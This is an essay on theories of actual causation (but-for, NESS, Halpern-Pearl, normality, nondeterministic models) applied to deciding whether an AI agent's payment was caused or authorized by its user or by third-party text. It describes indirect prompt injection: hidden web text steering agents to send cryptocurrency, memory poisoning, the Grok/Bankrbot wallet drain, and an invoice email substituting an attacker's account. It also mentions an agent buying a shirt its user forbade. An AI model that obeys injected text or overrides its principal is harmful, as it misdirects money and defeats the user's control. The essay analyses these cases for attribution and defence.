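# Actual causation and attributing an AI agent's actions to its principal

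## The question and a running example

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and whatever brought it about. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over it using cases in which several people or things contribute to one outcome, such as a fire that starts after two campers each drop a match in the same dry forest. AI agents create new cases. An agent is software built on a language model that can take actions, such as sending an email or moving money. It follows instructions from the person or organisation it serves, but it also reads text that other people wrote. If both the instructions and that text contribute to a payment, a bank deciding whether to refund it may need to know whose doing it was.

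### Agents and the text they read

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by what it can do beyond a plain language model, which takes one input and returns one output. An agent perceives its surroundings, keeps track of its state over many turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents.

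*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle such a system runs through. At each step the model receives a context, which holds the user's task and everything that has happened so far, and produces an action, usually with one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request by which the agent acts outside the conversation. It consists of a function, such as "send money", and its arguments, such as the amount and the account number. Other software executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the next step begins. The run ends when the model produces no more tool calls. By the fourth or fifth step, the user's request may be a few lines in a context made up mostly of text that other people wrote.

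An agent's principal is the person or organisation that authorizes the agent to act for them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, uses the same word for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a comparable scheme, which gives instructions from OpenAI, developers and users different levels of authority. In the simplest arrangement there is one principal, the user.

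Third-party content is everything the agent reads that someone other than the principal wrote, such as web pages, search results, files and incoming mail. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude should treat instructions in this material as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but act on what its principals want. The same rule applies to instructions in a report from another copy of Claude working under its direction.

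That rule describes how an agent ought to behave, but actual models follow it imperfectly because, as He and colleagues note, they cannot yet reliably tell instructions from data. In indirect prompt injection, attackers exploit this weakness to redirect an agent by placing instructions in third-party content rather than typing them into the user's side of the conversation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency. The effect can also be delayed. Chu describes how a document that an agent retrieves in a routine search can corrupt its long-term memory and alter its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session.

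A theft in May 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign blame. Text that a stranger posted on the social network X reportedly led two AI systems, the chatbot Grok and the payment bot Bankrbot, to send 3 billion DRB tokens out of a wallet linked to Grok's account. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000 and attributes the harm to a malfunction of the AI system. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* attributes it to a failure of the controls around the models, and reports that a rewrite of Bankrbot's software had dropped an earlier safeguard. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists Bankrbot's operator, Bankr, and Grok's maker, xAI, among the alleged developers, and lists Bankr and the X user as alleged deployers. Bankr's developer said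 that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, a rule that is hard to apply when the account belongs to a chatbot. The developer also said that 80% of the funds had been returned. The stranger, the two bots and the missing safeguard could all be causes of the same transfer, and knowing this does not settle whom the token holders should pursue for the rest.

### Three questions about one act

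A claim of general causation is about what tends to cause events of a kind, such as "Injected text makes agents misdirect payments." A claim of actual causation is about what caused a particular event, such as "This email made the agent misdirect this payment." Experiments mostly support general claims. For example, *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of live tests in which agents received tasks along with outside text that conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorized outcome being tested for occurred in 24.3% of runs without a defence and 2.9% with one.

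Figures like these help someone choose a defence, but they are much less useful for working out what caused a disputed payment. Suppose money went to the wrong account in a run where hostile text was present. The text may have caused the error, or the user may have mistyped a digit. A low success rate doesn't rule out the text, because an attack that fails 97 times in 100 is still a cause of the loss when it works.

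Establishing the actual cause of an action does not settle whether the principal authorized it or who must answer for it. The principal authorized the action if they gave permission for it and it fell within the limits of that permission. This can be determined from what the principal said and agreed to, without knowing how the agent works. Who must bear the loss or explain the action depends on contracts and laws, which can place that burden on someone who neither caused nor permitted the action, as when an employer pays for an employee's carelessness.

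Ahad and colleagues separate cause from authorization with a small example. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice but leaves out her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The number the tool returns has to influence the transfer, since the agent can't make the transfer without it. But the user chose Alice as the recipient, and supplying her account number gives the tool no authority over that choice.

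By contrast, Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order through the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate. Authorization is easy to settle here because the user said no. The cause of the purchase is unknown and could be wording on the retailer's page or simply an error by the model. Who should answer for the purchase is debatable, since the retailer may have received a valid digital credential that the user had approved weeks before, with nothing attached to it about this shirt.

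### Five versions of an invoice payment

Suppose a user runs a small firm and has an agent with access to the firm's email and bank account. The firm owes a supplier $2,400. The payment can come about in at least five ways.

| Case | The user's request | Third-party content | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pay this supplier $2,400, to this account number | None that matters | Pays the supplier |
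| B | Pay this supplier's invoice | The invoice, which has the account number on it | Pays the supplier |
| C | As in case A | An email from the supplier asking for the same payment | Pays the supplier |
| D | Pay this supplier's invoice | An email with text that substitutes another account | Pays the other account |
| E | Do whatever this list says | A list with a payment on it | Makes the payment |

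Case A is the baseline, and case B phrases the errand as most people would. The bank receives the same order in both. In such a run, according to He and colleagues, the user's intent ordinarily controls most of what the agent does, and outside material supplies facts and arguments.

In case C, the supplier is honest and the user wants the payment made. Which request the agent acted on can still matter, for example if the firm had already paid the invoice the week before. The user will then want to know whether the agent paid a second time because the user forgot the first payment and told it to pay, or because the supplier sent a reminder.

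Case D is an indirect prompt injection of the type that He and colleagues call data flow-based. The attacker uses only the tool that the errand already requires, and changes only an argument passed to it. Taking that tool away is not a workable defense, because the agent could then no longer pay the invoice. The case is realistic. *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a page by Sublime Security, which sells protection against such attacks, lists an invoice-fraud campaign from October 2026 that added injections aimed at email agents.

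A principal delegates when it leaves a detail or a choice to be settled by a source that the agent consults. Case E is an extreme form of this, because anyone who can edit the list can have the agent do anything, without any trick. The defence proposed by He and colleagues does not try to prevent this situation, because the user has explicitly let the content decide. This exception is narrow. In their example, a user has the agent read a webpage and then write to Alice if the page is in English and to Bob if it is not. The page may properly settle which of the two gets the message. If text on the page leads the agent to write to Carol, that is still an attack, because the user let the page decide only between Alice and Bob.

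### The example as equations

Let U = 1 if the user asks for the payment and 0 if not. Let D = 1 if the document (whatever third-party content the agent reads) asks for it, and let A = 1 if the agent pays. A structural model consists of variables like these and equations that give each variable's value in terms of the others. U and D get their values from outside the model, while A's equation describes how the agent responds.

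The equals sign in such an equation is read in only one direction. A = U means that the user's request determines whether the agent pays. If a bank blocked the payment, the user would still have made the request.

Different agents have different equations. An agent that takes orders only from its user has A = U. An agent that pays when anybody asks has A = max(U, D), which is 1 if either variable is 1. A cautious agent that pays only when the user's order and the supplier's demand match has A = min(U, D), which is 1 only if both variables are 1.

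| U | D | A = U | A = max(U, D) | A = min(U, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Case C is the top row, where all three agents pay. Even a complete log of the run contains U = 1, D = 1 and A = 1, so it fits every column. To tell the agents apart, someone has to find out what would have happened in the other rows.

In an intervention, we set one variable to a chosen value by hand, leave unchanged everything that does not depend on it, and calculate the rest from the equations. Removing the supplier's email is usually written do(D = 0). In case C, this stops the cautious agent from paying but does not change whether the other two agents pay. If we restore the email and apply do(U = 0) instead, only the agent that obeys anybody still pays.

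Setting D to 0 differs from looking up past runs in which D happened to be 0. Suppose the user tends to ask for a payment just after reading the supplier's reminder, and the agent finds the same reminder in the inbox. Payments and reminders then occur together in the firm's history, and a bookkeeper might conclude that the agent acts on suppliers' emails. But the same pattern would appear if A = U and the agent ignored every email it read, because the reminder prompts the user to ask and the agent pays when the user asks. In that case, deleting the email from the agent's context after the user has asked would reveal the bookkeeper's mistake, because the agent would still pay.

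With a running agent, an intervention means executing the run again with one input changed. He and colleagues model each action as a random draw from the probabilities that the model assigns, so the same context can lead to a payment on one run and a question to the user on the next. A more accurate equation is A = f(U, D, ε), where ε represents the randomness in that draw. If the agent does not pay on a rerun without the email, the reason may be the missing email or a different value of ε. Fifty reruns would give a good estimate of how often such an agent pays without such an email. But that is again a general causal claim about runs of this kind, whereas the dispute is about one run, and possibly nobody recorded its value of ε.

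The choice of variables matters as well. In case B the invoice supplies the account number, which D does not capture, so the model needs another variable, N, where N = 1 if the agent can find the number. The agent pays only if the user asks and the number is there, so A = min(U, N). In case D, A = 1 does not describe what went wrong precisely enough, since the user did want a payment. Let R = 1 if the money goes to the other account. That happens only if the user asks for a payment and the email substitutes the account, so R = min(U, D). Without the user's request no money would have moved, and without the email it would have gone to the supplier. In case E, U = 1 stands for the user's blanket order, and A = min(U, D) because the agent makes the payment only if the user has given the order and the payment is on the list.

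Cases B, D and E therefore share one equation, in which the user's words and someone else's text are each necessary and together sufficient. B is a routine errand, D is a theft, and in E the user has left the decision to whoever wrote the list. The equation doesn't distinguish these cases because it has no term for what the user permitted.

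## Definitions of an actual cause

Equations such as A = max(U, D) describe how an agent would respond to any combination of requests. To decide what caused a particular payment, we also need a definition of actual causation, which is a rule for identifying an outcome's causes from the equations and the facts of the case. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed many such rules. The main ones agree on Case A, so we start there. The user asked for the payment (U = 1), no document contained a request for it (D = 0), and the agent paid (A = 1). We assume that this agent pays whenever there is a request from either source, so A = max(U, D).

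### The but-for test

One event is a but-for cause of another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. In case A, do(U = 0) gives A = max(0, 0) = 0, so the agent would not have paid without the request. The request is therefore a but-for cause of the payment.

The idea goes back at least to 1748, when David Hume wrote that a cause is an object followed by another, where "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". David Lewis based his influential 1973 account on comparisons between possible worlds. On his account, the payment depends on the request if the agent does not pay in the worlds most like ours in which the user makes no request. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2018), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern points out that a structural model gives this comparison a definite meaning, because the closest world is the one we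 get by fixing one variable and leaving every other equation unchanged. He also describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where people seek compensation for harm.

The but-for test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks men's credit scores and turns everyone else away. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and the bank refuses her. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still refused her. If her credit had been good, the bank would have refused her without checking it. Neither her sex nor her credit is a but-for cause, although the bank plainly refused her because she is a woman.

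### The NESS test

Lawyers have their own repair. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed it in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and from 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it as the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition C is a cause of E if some set of conditions that includes C meets three requirements:

- every condition in the set actually held
- the set was sufficient for E
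- the set without C was not sufficient for E

J. L. Mackie's closely related INUS condition (1965) defines a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. In case A, the set containing only U = 1 is sufficient for the payment. Removing U = 1 leaves the empty set, which is not sufficient, so the request is a cause.

Halpern objected in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined, and repeated the objection in 2018 with a story adapted from Wright. Claire poisons a cup of tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for her death, and the drinking alone does not, so the poisoning passes the test. Wright answered that the set must also contain the fact that Pamela was alive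 when the poison took effect, which she was not. Halpern replied that the poisoning and the drinking are just as sufficient without that addition, because Pamela is either alive when the poison takes effect and killed by it, or already dead. It is also unclear where to stop adding conditions, since the set could include the fact that Pamela was not immune or that nobody gave her an antidote. Alice's bad credit passes the test in the same way, because the bank refuses people with bad credit whether or not it checks their scores.

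Halpern's own repair, in the 2008 paper, is to require that a set remain sufficient when we add any other facts that held on the occasion. The poisoning fails this test because we can add the fact that the poison's effect did not kill Pamela. However, he also requires the set to be sufficient under all background conditions, which is very demanding. If bad weather could have prevented an election, then no set of votes is sufficient for the winner's victory, and the victory has no cause.

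Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, argues that structural equations already supply what the test lacks. By "sufficient" Wright means that the conditions of a causal law hold and the effect follows by that law. Beckers treats the equation for each variable as a statement of the causal laws for it, and rebuilds the test in steps:

1. A set of facts is sufficient for E = e if the equation for E gives e whatever values the remaining variables take.
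2. C = c is a direct cause of E = e if C = c and some other facts of the occasion are sufficient for E = e, and those other facts without C = c are not.
3. C = c is a cause of E = e if a chain of direct causes leads from one to the other.

This gives the right answer about Alice. Let F = 1 if an applicant fails a credit check. The bank refuses an applicant who is not a man or who has F = 1. Credit itself does not appear in the equation for refusal, so Alice's bad credit could have caused the refusal only by making her fail a check. The bank never checked her credit, so F = 0 and her bad credit did not cause the refusal. Her sex does appear in the equation and was sufficient by itself for the bank to refuse her.

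The chains also produce results that Beckers considers unacceptable. In another of his examples, a trainee assassin loses his nerve, so his supervisor shoots the victim instead. The trainee's failure to shoot causes the supervisor to shoot, and her shot causes the death, so his failure counts as a cause of the death. To prevent such results, Beckers's Counterfactual NESS definition also requires that there be an alternative to C = c that would not have caused the same effect along the same route or part of it. The trainee's failure does not meet this condition, because shooting would have caused the death more directly. In case A, the request meets the condition because the alternative is no request and no payment.

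### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl started from the but-for test instead, and looked for circumstances in which it would give the right answer. They published a definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again. All three versions apply to a given model with given background conditions, and all have three clauses:

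- **AC1.** The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** Under some permitted contingency, changing the candidate cause would have changed the outcome.
- **AC3.** The candidate cause is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause. The versions of the definition differ only in AC2.

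A contingency is a setting of variables other than the candidate cause. In the original version, we divide the model's variables into a set W, which we may set to any values, and a set Z, which contains the candidate cause and all the remaining variables. AC2 first requires a setting of W under which changing the candidate cause to some other value prevents the outcome. It also requires that the outcome occur when we restore the candidate cause and keep that setting of W, no matter which variables in Z we also return to their actual values. This second requirement is meant to exclude factors that matter only because of the changes we made to W.

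It does not block all of them. In 2003, Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample about a loaded gun that nobody fires, and a variant of case A has the same equations. Suppose the agent pays if the user asks, or if a sender on an approved list emails a demand. Let L = 1 if the supplier is on the list, so that A = max(U, min(L, D)). The supplier is on the list but has sent no email, and the agent pays because the user asked. The listing played no part in the payment, but it is a cause under the original definition, because we may consider a contingency in which the user did not ask and the supplier did send a demand, where the payment depends on the listing.

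The 2005 update requires that the outcome still occur even if we make only some of the changes to W. If we remove the user's request but do not add the email, the agent does not pay even though the supplier is still on the list, so the listing is no longer a cause.

Halpern's 2015 modification is simpler. We may no longer give other variables new values, and may only freeze them at the values they actually had. In symbols, X = x satisfies AC2 for an outcome φ if there are a set of variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ such that

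[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

If we set X to x′ and hold W at its actual value w, φ does not occur. The extra requirement about restoring the candidate cause becomes redundant, because restoring it returns every variable to its actual value. Halpern made the change because people who argue about a cause point to what actually happened. The unused listing is not a cause under this definition. The supplier sent no email, so the outcome does not depend on the listing, whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

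Alice's case shows why freezing is useful. If we change her sex and let everything else follow, she fails a credit check and the bank still refuses her. But she did not actually fail a check, so we can freeze F at 0. If we then change her sex, she gets the loan, so her sex is a cause of the refusal. Freezing does not make her credit a cause, because the bank refuses her whatever her score is.

Halpern uses the term "witness" for the combination of the frozen variables, their values and the alternative value of the cause. For Alice, the witness is F frozen at 0 and the alternative value "man". In case A we don't need to freeze anything, so the witness is just the alternative U = 0. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) treats but-for causes as the special case in which no variables are frozen. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions,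 so the choice between them makes no difference in case A.

The choice of definition matters when either of two factors is enough to produce the outcome. In Halpern's standard example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Under the original and updated definitions, the lightning is a cause, because we may consider a contingency without the match. The modified definition does not allow that contingency, since the arsonist did drop the match. We have to change both factors to prevent the fire, so the cause is the lightning and the match together. Halpern calls each factor part of a cause, and observes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one. Case C, where the user and the supplier both ask for the payment, has the same form if the agent pays when anybody asks.

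He also proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both the original and the updated ones. The reverse does not hold, and an example from Jonathan Livengood shows why that is an advantage. A candidate wins an election 17–2. Under the older definitions, the two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if we add a third candidate who received no votes. This is because the older definitions let us imagine that eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, making the result 9–2–8. If one of the loser's two supporters had then switched as well, the third candidate would have tied the winner 9–9. The modified definition does not let us move the eight votes, so the two voters are not causes.

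The modification also makes causes easier to compute. But Halpern shows that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large model.

### Production and dependence

In "Two Concepts of Causation" (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall argued that people use the word "cause" for two different relations. An outcome depends on an event if it would not have happened without that event. An event produces an outcome if it brings the outcome about through a connected process. Both hold in case A, because the agent would not have paid without the request, and the request led to the payment by entering the agent's context and prompting a tool call.

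Production and dependence can also occur without each other. Alice's sex led the bank to refuse her, but the refusal did not depend on it. Conversely, suppose the firm's bank had blocked payments to this supplier and a clerk lifted the block the day before the payment. The payment depends on the clerk's action, but the clerk did not produce it. Similarly, Bankrbot's developers reportedly dropped a safeguard before the May 2026 theft. The transfer may have depended on the safeguard's absence, but the process that moved the tokens ran from the stranger's post through the two bots.

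The but-for test and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition both test only for dependence, although the modified definition brings in some information about which process ran by freezing variables at their actual values. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing multi-agent systems after something has gone wrong, checks process first and dependence second. It discards commands whose effect never reached the outcome, then applies the modified definition to the remaining candidates. Its model gives omissions, such as an order to halt that nobody sent, their own variables. This matters for assigning responsibility because an accident may depend on the absence of an order, even though an unsent order cannot produce anything.

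### Choosing the variables

The definitions give the right answer about Alice only if the model contains the variable F. Without F, the bank's policy reduces to refusing anyone who is not a man or has bad credit. That rule correctly predicts the decision for every applicant, but it treats sex and credit symmetrically, and under the modified definition they become two parts of a single cause.

Halpern concludes from cases like this that we need a variable whose value depends on which candidate produced the outcome to argue that one was the cause and another was not. For example, if two people fired at a victim from different sides, the variable could be the side on which the bullet entered. The log of the run in case C contains no such variable.

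What counts as a cause can also depend on which values a variable can take in the model. Halpern discusses a case of Wright's in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause an injury. Under the updated definition, the smaller discharge is a cause if the first defendant could have discharged 4 units instead, but not if the first defendant's only options were 15 units or none. Halpern suggests that the model should reflect the options the defendant really had.

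This dependence on the model is a serious problem in a dispute, because each side can build the model that suits it. Only variables in the model can be causes, so a company that leaves out the variable for a missing safeguard will never find that its absence caused a loss. Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the events, and he says that informal and legal arguments are often about this anyway. He's probably right about that, but as he acknowledges, the formalism doesn't determine which model is correct.

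People who agree on a model may still disagree about which definition to apply. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reviews four versions of AC2 and reports that a universal definition has been hard to find and that some authors now argue for several. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends the approach to other theories of counterfactuals, including Lewis's, and leaves the set of permitted witnesses as a parameter, so whoever uses the definition has to choose the permitted witnesses as well as the variables.

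### Normality

Even a full set of equations may not be enough to identify actual causes. Halpern's 2008 paper discusses an assassin who decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, has put an antidote in the cup. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. Because the equations have the same form, any definition that uses only the equations must treat the antidote as it treats the lightning. But most people would call the lightning a cause of the fire and not call the antidote a cause of the survival.

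The same problem can arise in case A. Suppose the firm has a filter that removes injected text from its email, but nobody has sent any, so the filter does nothing. The money reaches the supplier. Under the updated definition, the filter is still a cause of the money's arrival, because we may imagine an attack that the filter would have stopped. Under the modified definition, the filter is part of a cause, together with the absence of an attack.

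Halpern addresses this by adding a ranking of how normal different situations are. A contingency then counts only if the situation it leads to is at least as normal as what actually happened. In 2008 he ranked situations with numbers, and his later version also allows two situations to be incomparable. In the coffee case, the antidote makes what actually happened unusual, and the poison makes the contingency unusual. The two situations are incomparable, so the contingency does not count and the antidote is not a cause.

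Halpern himself raises the worry that this gives the modeller too much freedom, because a modeller can make any claim of causation false by choosing a suitable ranking. He replies that research on how people make causal judgments narrows the choice of ranking, since people tend to regard something as normal if it is frequent, morally right or in line with a convention. The law adds its own standards, such as the terms of a contract or the conduct of a reasonable person.

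These standards can conflict, however, so normality helps most when everyone already agrees on which one applies. Suppose that attacks arrive on most days and few firms use a filter. If we judge normality by frequency, an attack on an unprotected firm is more normal than a day without an attack at a protected one, so the filter is a cause of the money's safe arrival. If we judge it by what people are permitted to do, an attack is abnormal however often it happens, and the filter is not a cause.

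### Agents that behave randomly

All these definitions were developed mainly for deterministic models, in which the inputs fix the outcome. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) notes that very few studies cover nondeterministic models. Definitions for language-model agents must cover them, because the agents' choices are partly random.

One way to keep the definitions is to treat the randomness as a background condition, ε in A = f(U, D, ε). For each run, there is then a fact about what the agent would have done without the request, even if nobody knows it. Suppose an agent pays in 95% of test runs when the user asks and in 1% when nobody does. If the random draw is independent of whether the user asks, the agent would pay either way in at most 1% of runs. So if it paid after a request, the chance that it would have paid anyway is at most 1 in 95, and the probability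 that the request was a but-for cause is at least 98.9%.

Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, questions whether there must always be a definite answer about what would have happened otherwise. If a patient received no treatment and did not recover, a deterministic model must contain a fact about whether treatment would have cured her, which he thinks is often too much to assume. In his models, an equation can give a set of possible values instead of a single one. When we ask what would have happened under other conditions, any equation whose inputs have not changed must give the value it actually gave. If the inputs have changed, any value in the set is possible.

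*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) builds a definition of actual causation on this basis. An outcome depends on an event if the outcome might not have happened without the event. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome depends on it in some suitably simplified version of the model. The simplification removes causal links while keeping all existing dependence and adding as little new dependence as possible.

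In case A, the payment depends on the user's request if the agent might not have paid without it, which is true of any sensible agent. But when the agent is a language model, irrelevant inputs can meet this condition too. Suppose the agent's context also contains an irrelevant newsletter, and the agent sometimes pays at once and sometimes asks for confirmation. The model's output probabilities are a function of the whole context, so the newsletter is one of the inputs to the equation for A. Deleting it changes the inputs, and the agent might then have asked for confirmation instead of paying, so the payment depends on the newsletter too. To distinguish the newsletter from the request, we need to know how much each one changes the probability of payment.

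Urbaniak and colleagues propose a score that uses such probabilities. Under the modified definition, one witness is enough to make something a cause. Their score instead averages over many possible witnesses and alternative values, and they estimate it by random sampling. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. However, sampling can miss a rare witness, or many uninformative witnesses can outweigh it in the average. The method also requires a probabilistic causal model for sampling counterfactual outcomes, so someone must still choose the variables.

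## When the principal and a document ask for the same action

In case C, the user tells the agent to pay a supplier $2,400 and the supplier requests the same payment by email, so U = 1, D = 1 and A = 1. The definitions give the most different results for an agent that pays at anyone's request, whose equation is A = max(U, D).

### An agent that acts on either request

This agent pays unless we remove both requests, so neither request is a but-for cause of the payment. If the firm had already paid this invoice and wants to know why it paid twice, the supplier who sent the reminder and the user who gave the order can each truthfully say that the firm would have paid again without their request.

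This is overdetermination, in which two factors both operate and either would have been enough alone. Lewis (1986), in a postscript to his paper "Causation", distinguishes it from preemption, in which one factor produces the effect and the other would have produced it if the first had been absent. In overdetermination there is no reason to call one factor a cause and not the other, so either both are causes or neither is.

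Under the NESS test, each request is a cause because each was sufficient for the payment by itself. Under the Halpern-Pearl definitions, the two requests are like the lightning and the match in the forest fire. Each request is a cause under the original and updated versions, but under the modified version the pair is the cause and each request is part of it.

The cautious agent pays only when the user's order and the supplier's demand match, which gives A = min(U, D). Removing either request stops the payment, so each is a but-for cause and counts as a cause under all the definitions.

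| Test | A = max(U, D) | A = min(U, D) |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither request is a cause | Each request is a cause |
| NESS | Each request is a cause | Each request is a cause |
| Original and updated Halpern-Pearl | Each request is a cause | Each request is a cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | The pair is the cause | Each request is a cause |

Halpern sees an advantage in both approaches. The older definitions let us call each request a cause, not just part of one, while the modified definition distinguishes the two agents. That distinction is useful in practice because either the user or the supplier could have prevented the cautious agent's duplicate payment by staying silent, but neither alone could have prevented the payment by the agent that obeys anybody.

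A richer model can change which events count as causes under the modified definition. Halpern adds variables to the forest fire example that record whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. The equivalent for the agent would be a log recording its grounds for paying as "user only", "email only" or "both". In case C the two "only" entries are 0. If we hold them at 0 and remove the user's request, the agent has no remaining ground for paying, so the request becomes a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so does the email.

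A log that treats the two requests differently can make only one of them a cause. If the only entry is "email only", the agent pays when the user asks or when that entry is 1. Holding the entry at 0 and removing the user's request stops the payment, but removing the email does not, so only the user's request is a cause. The log's designer may therefore determine which request counts as a cause without meaning to.

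### Running the agent with each request alone

An ordinary log of case C fits several equations, so we need two more runs to narrow them down, one with only the user's request and one with only the email.

| User's request alone | Email alone | Equation | What this suggests about case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Does not pay | A = U | The user's request caused the payment, and the email made no difference |
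| Does not pay | Pays | A = D | The email caused the payment, and the user's request made no difference |
| Pays | Pays | A = max(U, D) | Either request was enough |
| Does not pay | Does not pay | A = min(U, D) | The agent needed both requests |

An agent with A = D ignores its user and would pay just as readily if a stranger demanded it. Such an agent would be easy to overlook in case C, because the user wanted the payment and got it.

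If the agent pays when given either request alone, we should also run it with neither. It may still pay, perhaps because the supplier is on a monthly schedule, and in that case neither request is a cause, nor are the two together. Payment in both single-request runs also doesn't rule out preemption, since the agent may consult the email only when the user has said nothing.

Because agents behave partly at random, each cell in the table is really a frequency. An agent might pay in 60% of runs with the user's request alone, 5% with the email alone and 95% with both. The user's request is often enough by itself, but the email makes the payment considerably more likely, so no single row describes this agent well.

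Even without randomness, a source may contribute to an outcome that it could not have produced alone. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, describes two people who poison Bob. Julie gives him a full dose, which is enough to kill him, and Jane gives him half a dose. Under the NESS test and the modified definition, Jane is not a cause of his death. Under the older Halpern-Pearl definitions she is, because we may suppose that Julie also gave only half a dose. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane is a cause under the NESS test and the modified definition too. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on what Julie could have done instead, and prefers to treat any causal contribution as a cause.

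An agent might weigh requests in a similar way. It might pay an invoice if the user firmly orders it to, or if the user only mentions the invoice vaguely but the supplier has also emailed a demand. If the user's order was firm, the two extra runs would suggest that the email was irrelevant. A third run with a vaguer order would show that the agent gives the email some weight, but this is weak evidence that the email helped cause a payment for which the user's firm order was enough.

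The two requests may also have the same origin, as when the supplier's reminder email prompts the user to tell the agent to pay. Deleting the email from the agent's context would then not stop the payment. But if the supplier had never sent it, the user would not have told the agent to pay, and the agent would not have paid. Sending the email is therefore a but-for cause of the payment, although its presence in the agent's context is not.

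The model needs separate variables for the email and the agent's copy of it. If D stands for both, the equations are U = D and A = max(U, D). Setting D to 0 then stops the payment, and the user's order is not even part of a cause under the modified definition. With separate variables, the order and the agent's copy are again two parts of one cause. *Overdetermination and causal connections*, published in 2025, supports separating them because it argues that what matters is how the causes are connected to their shared effect. Here the user's order and the copy in the inbox reach the agent by separate routes, even though both come from one email.

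### Describing the payment more exactly

Some philosophers reply that overdetermination disappears once we describe the outcome precisely. With both requests, the agent might pay at 9:02 and quote the supplier's reference in the memo line. With only the user's order, it might have paid at 9:01 with a different memo. The exact payment that occurred then depended on both requests, so each is an ordinary but-for cause. Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that all supposed cases of overdetermination are of this kind, according to Schaffer's *Overdetermining Causes* (2003).

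Lewis calls an event fragile to the extent that it could not have happened at a different time or in a different manner. If eight members of a firing squad shoot a prisoner, any seven of the bullets would have killed him in a slightly different way. So if we treat his death as extremely fragile, it depends on every shot.

Lewis objects that extreme fragility produces far too many causes. Suppose a gentle soldier in the squad did not shoot. His bullet, the ninth, would also have changed the death slightly, so on this view his failure to shoot is as much a cause of the death as anyone's shot. In another example, a man eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. His full stomach slows the poison and slightly changes the time and manner of his death, but we would not ordinarily say the dinner caused it. To avoid such results, we would need strict standards of fragility for overdetermining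 causes and lenient ones elsewhere. Lewis calls the task of explaining this double standard "not so much unfinished as unbegun".

The objection is especially serious for language models. If we define the payment by the exact wording of its memo, even an irrelevant newsletter in the agent's context may be one of the payment's causes.

In *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2000), Lewis asks whether the outcome would have happened when and how it did, rather than whether a slightly different event would have been the same event. He admits that this still lets in spurious causes, since even a distant planet slightly affects the path of a thrown rock. He replies that we may neglect small differences, and that two factors which make roughly equal differences are joint causes. This would help separate the user's order from the newsletter. In *Events and Their Counterparts*, McDonnell (2015) also tries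 to rescue the appeal to fragility, by letting context determine which variations count as the same event. A bank investigating fraud could then ignore the memo, while an accountant matching payments to invoices might not.

These proposals do not help if the second request makes no difference to the outcome. *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination* (2014) argues that some overdetermination is not really joint causation, using events that stay the same when an extra cause is added. Tool calls look like good examples, because an agent with one request may issue the same call, character for character, as an agent with two.

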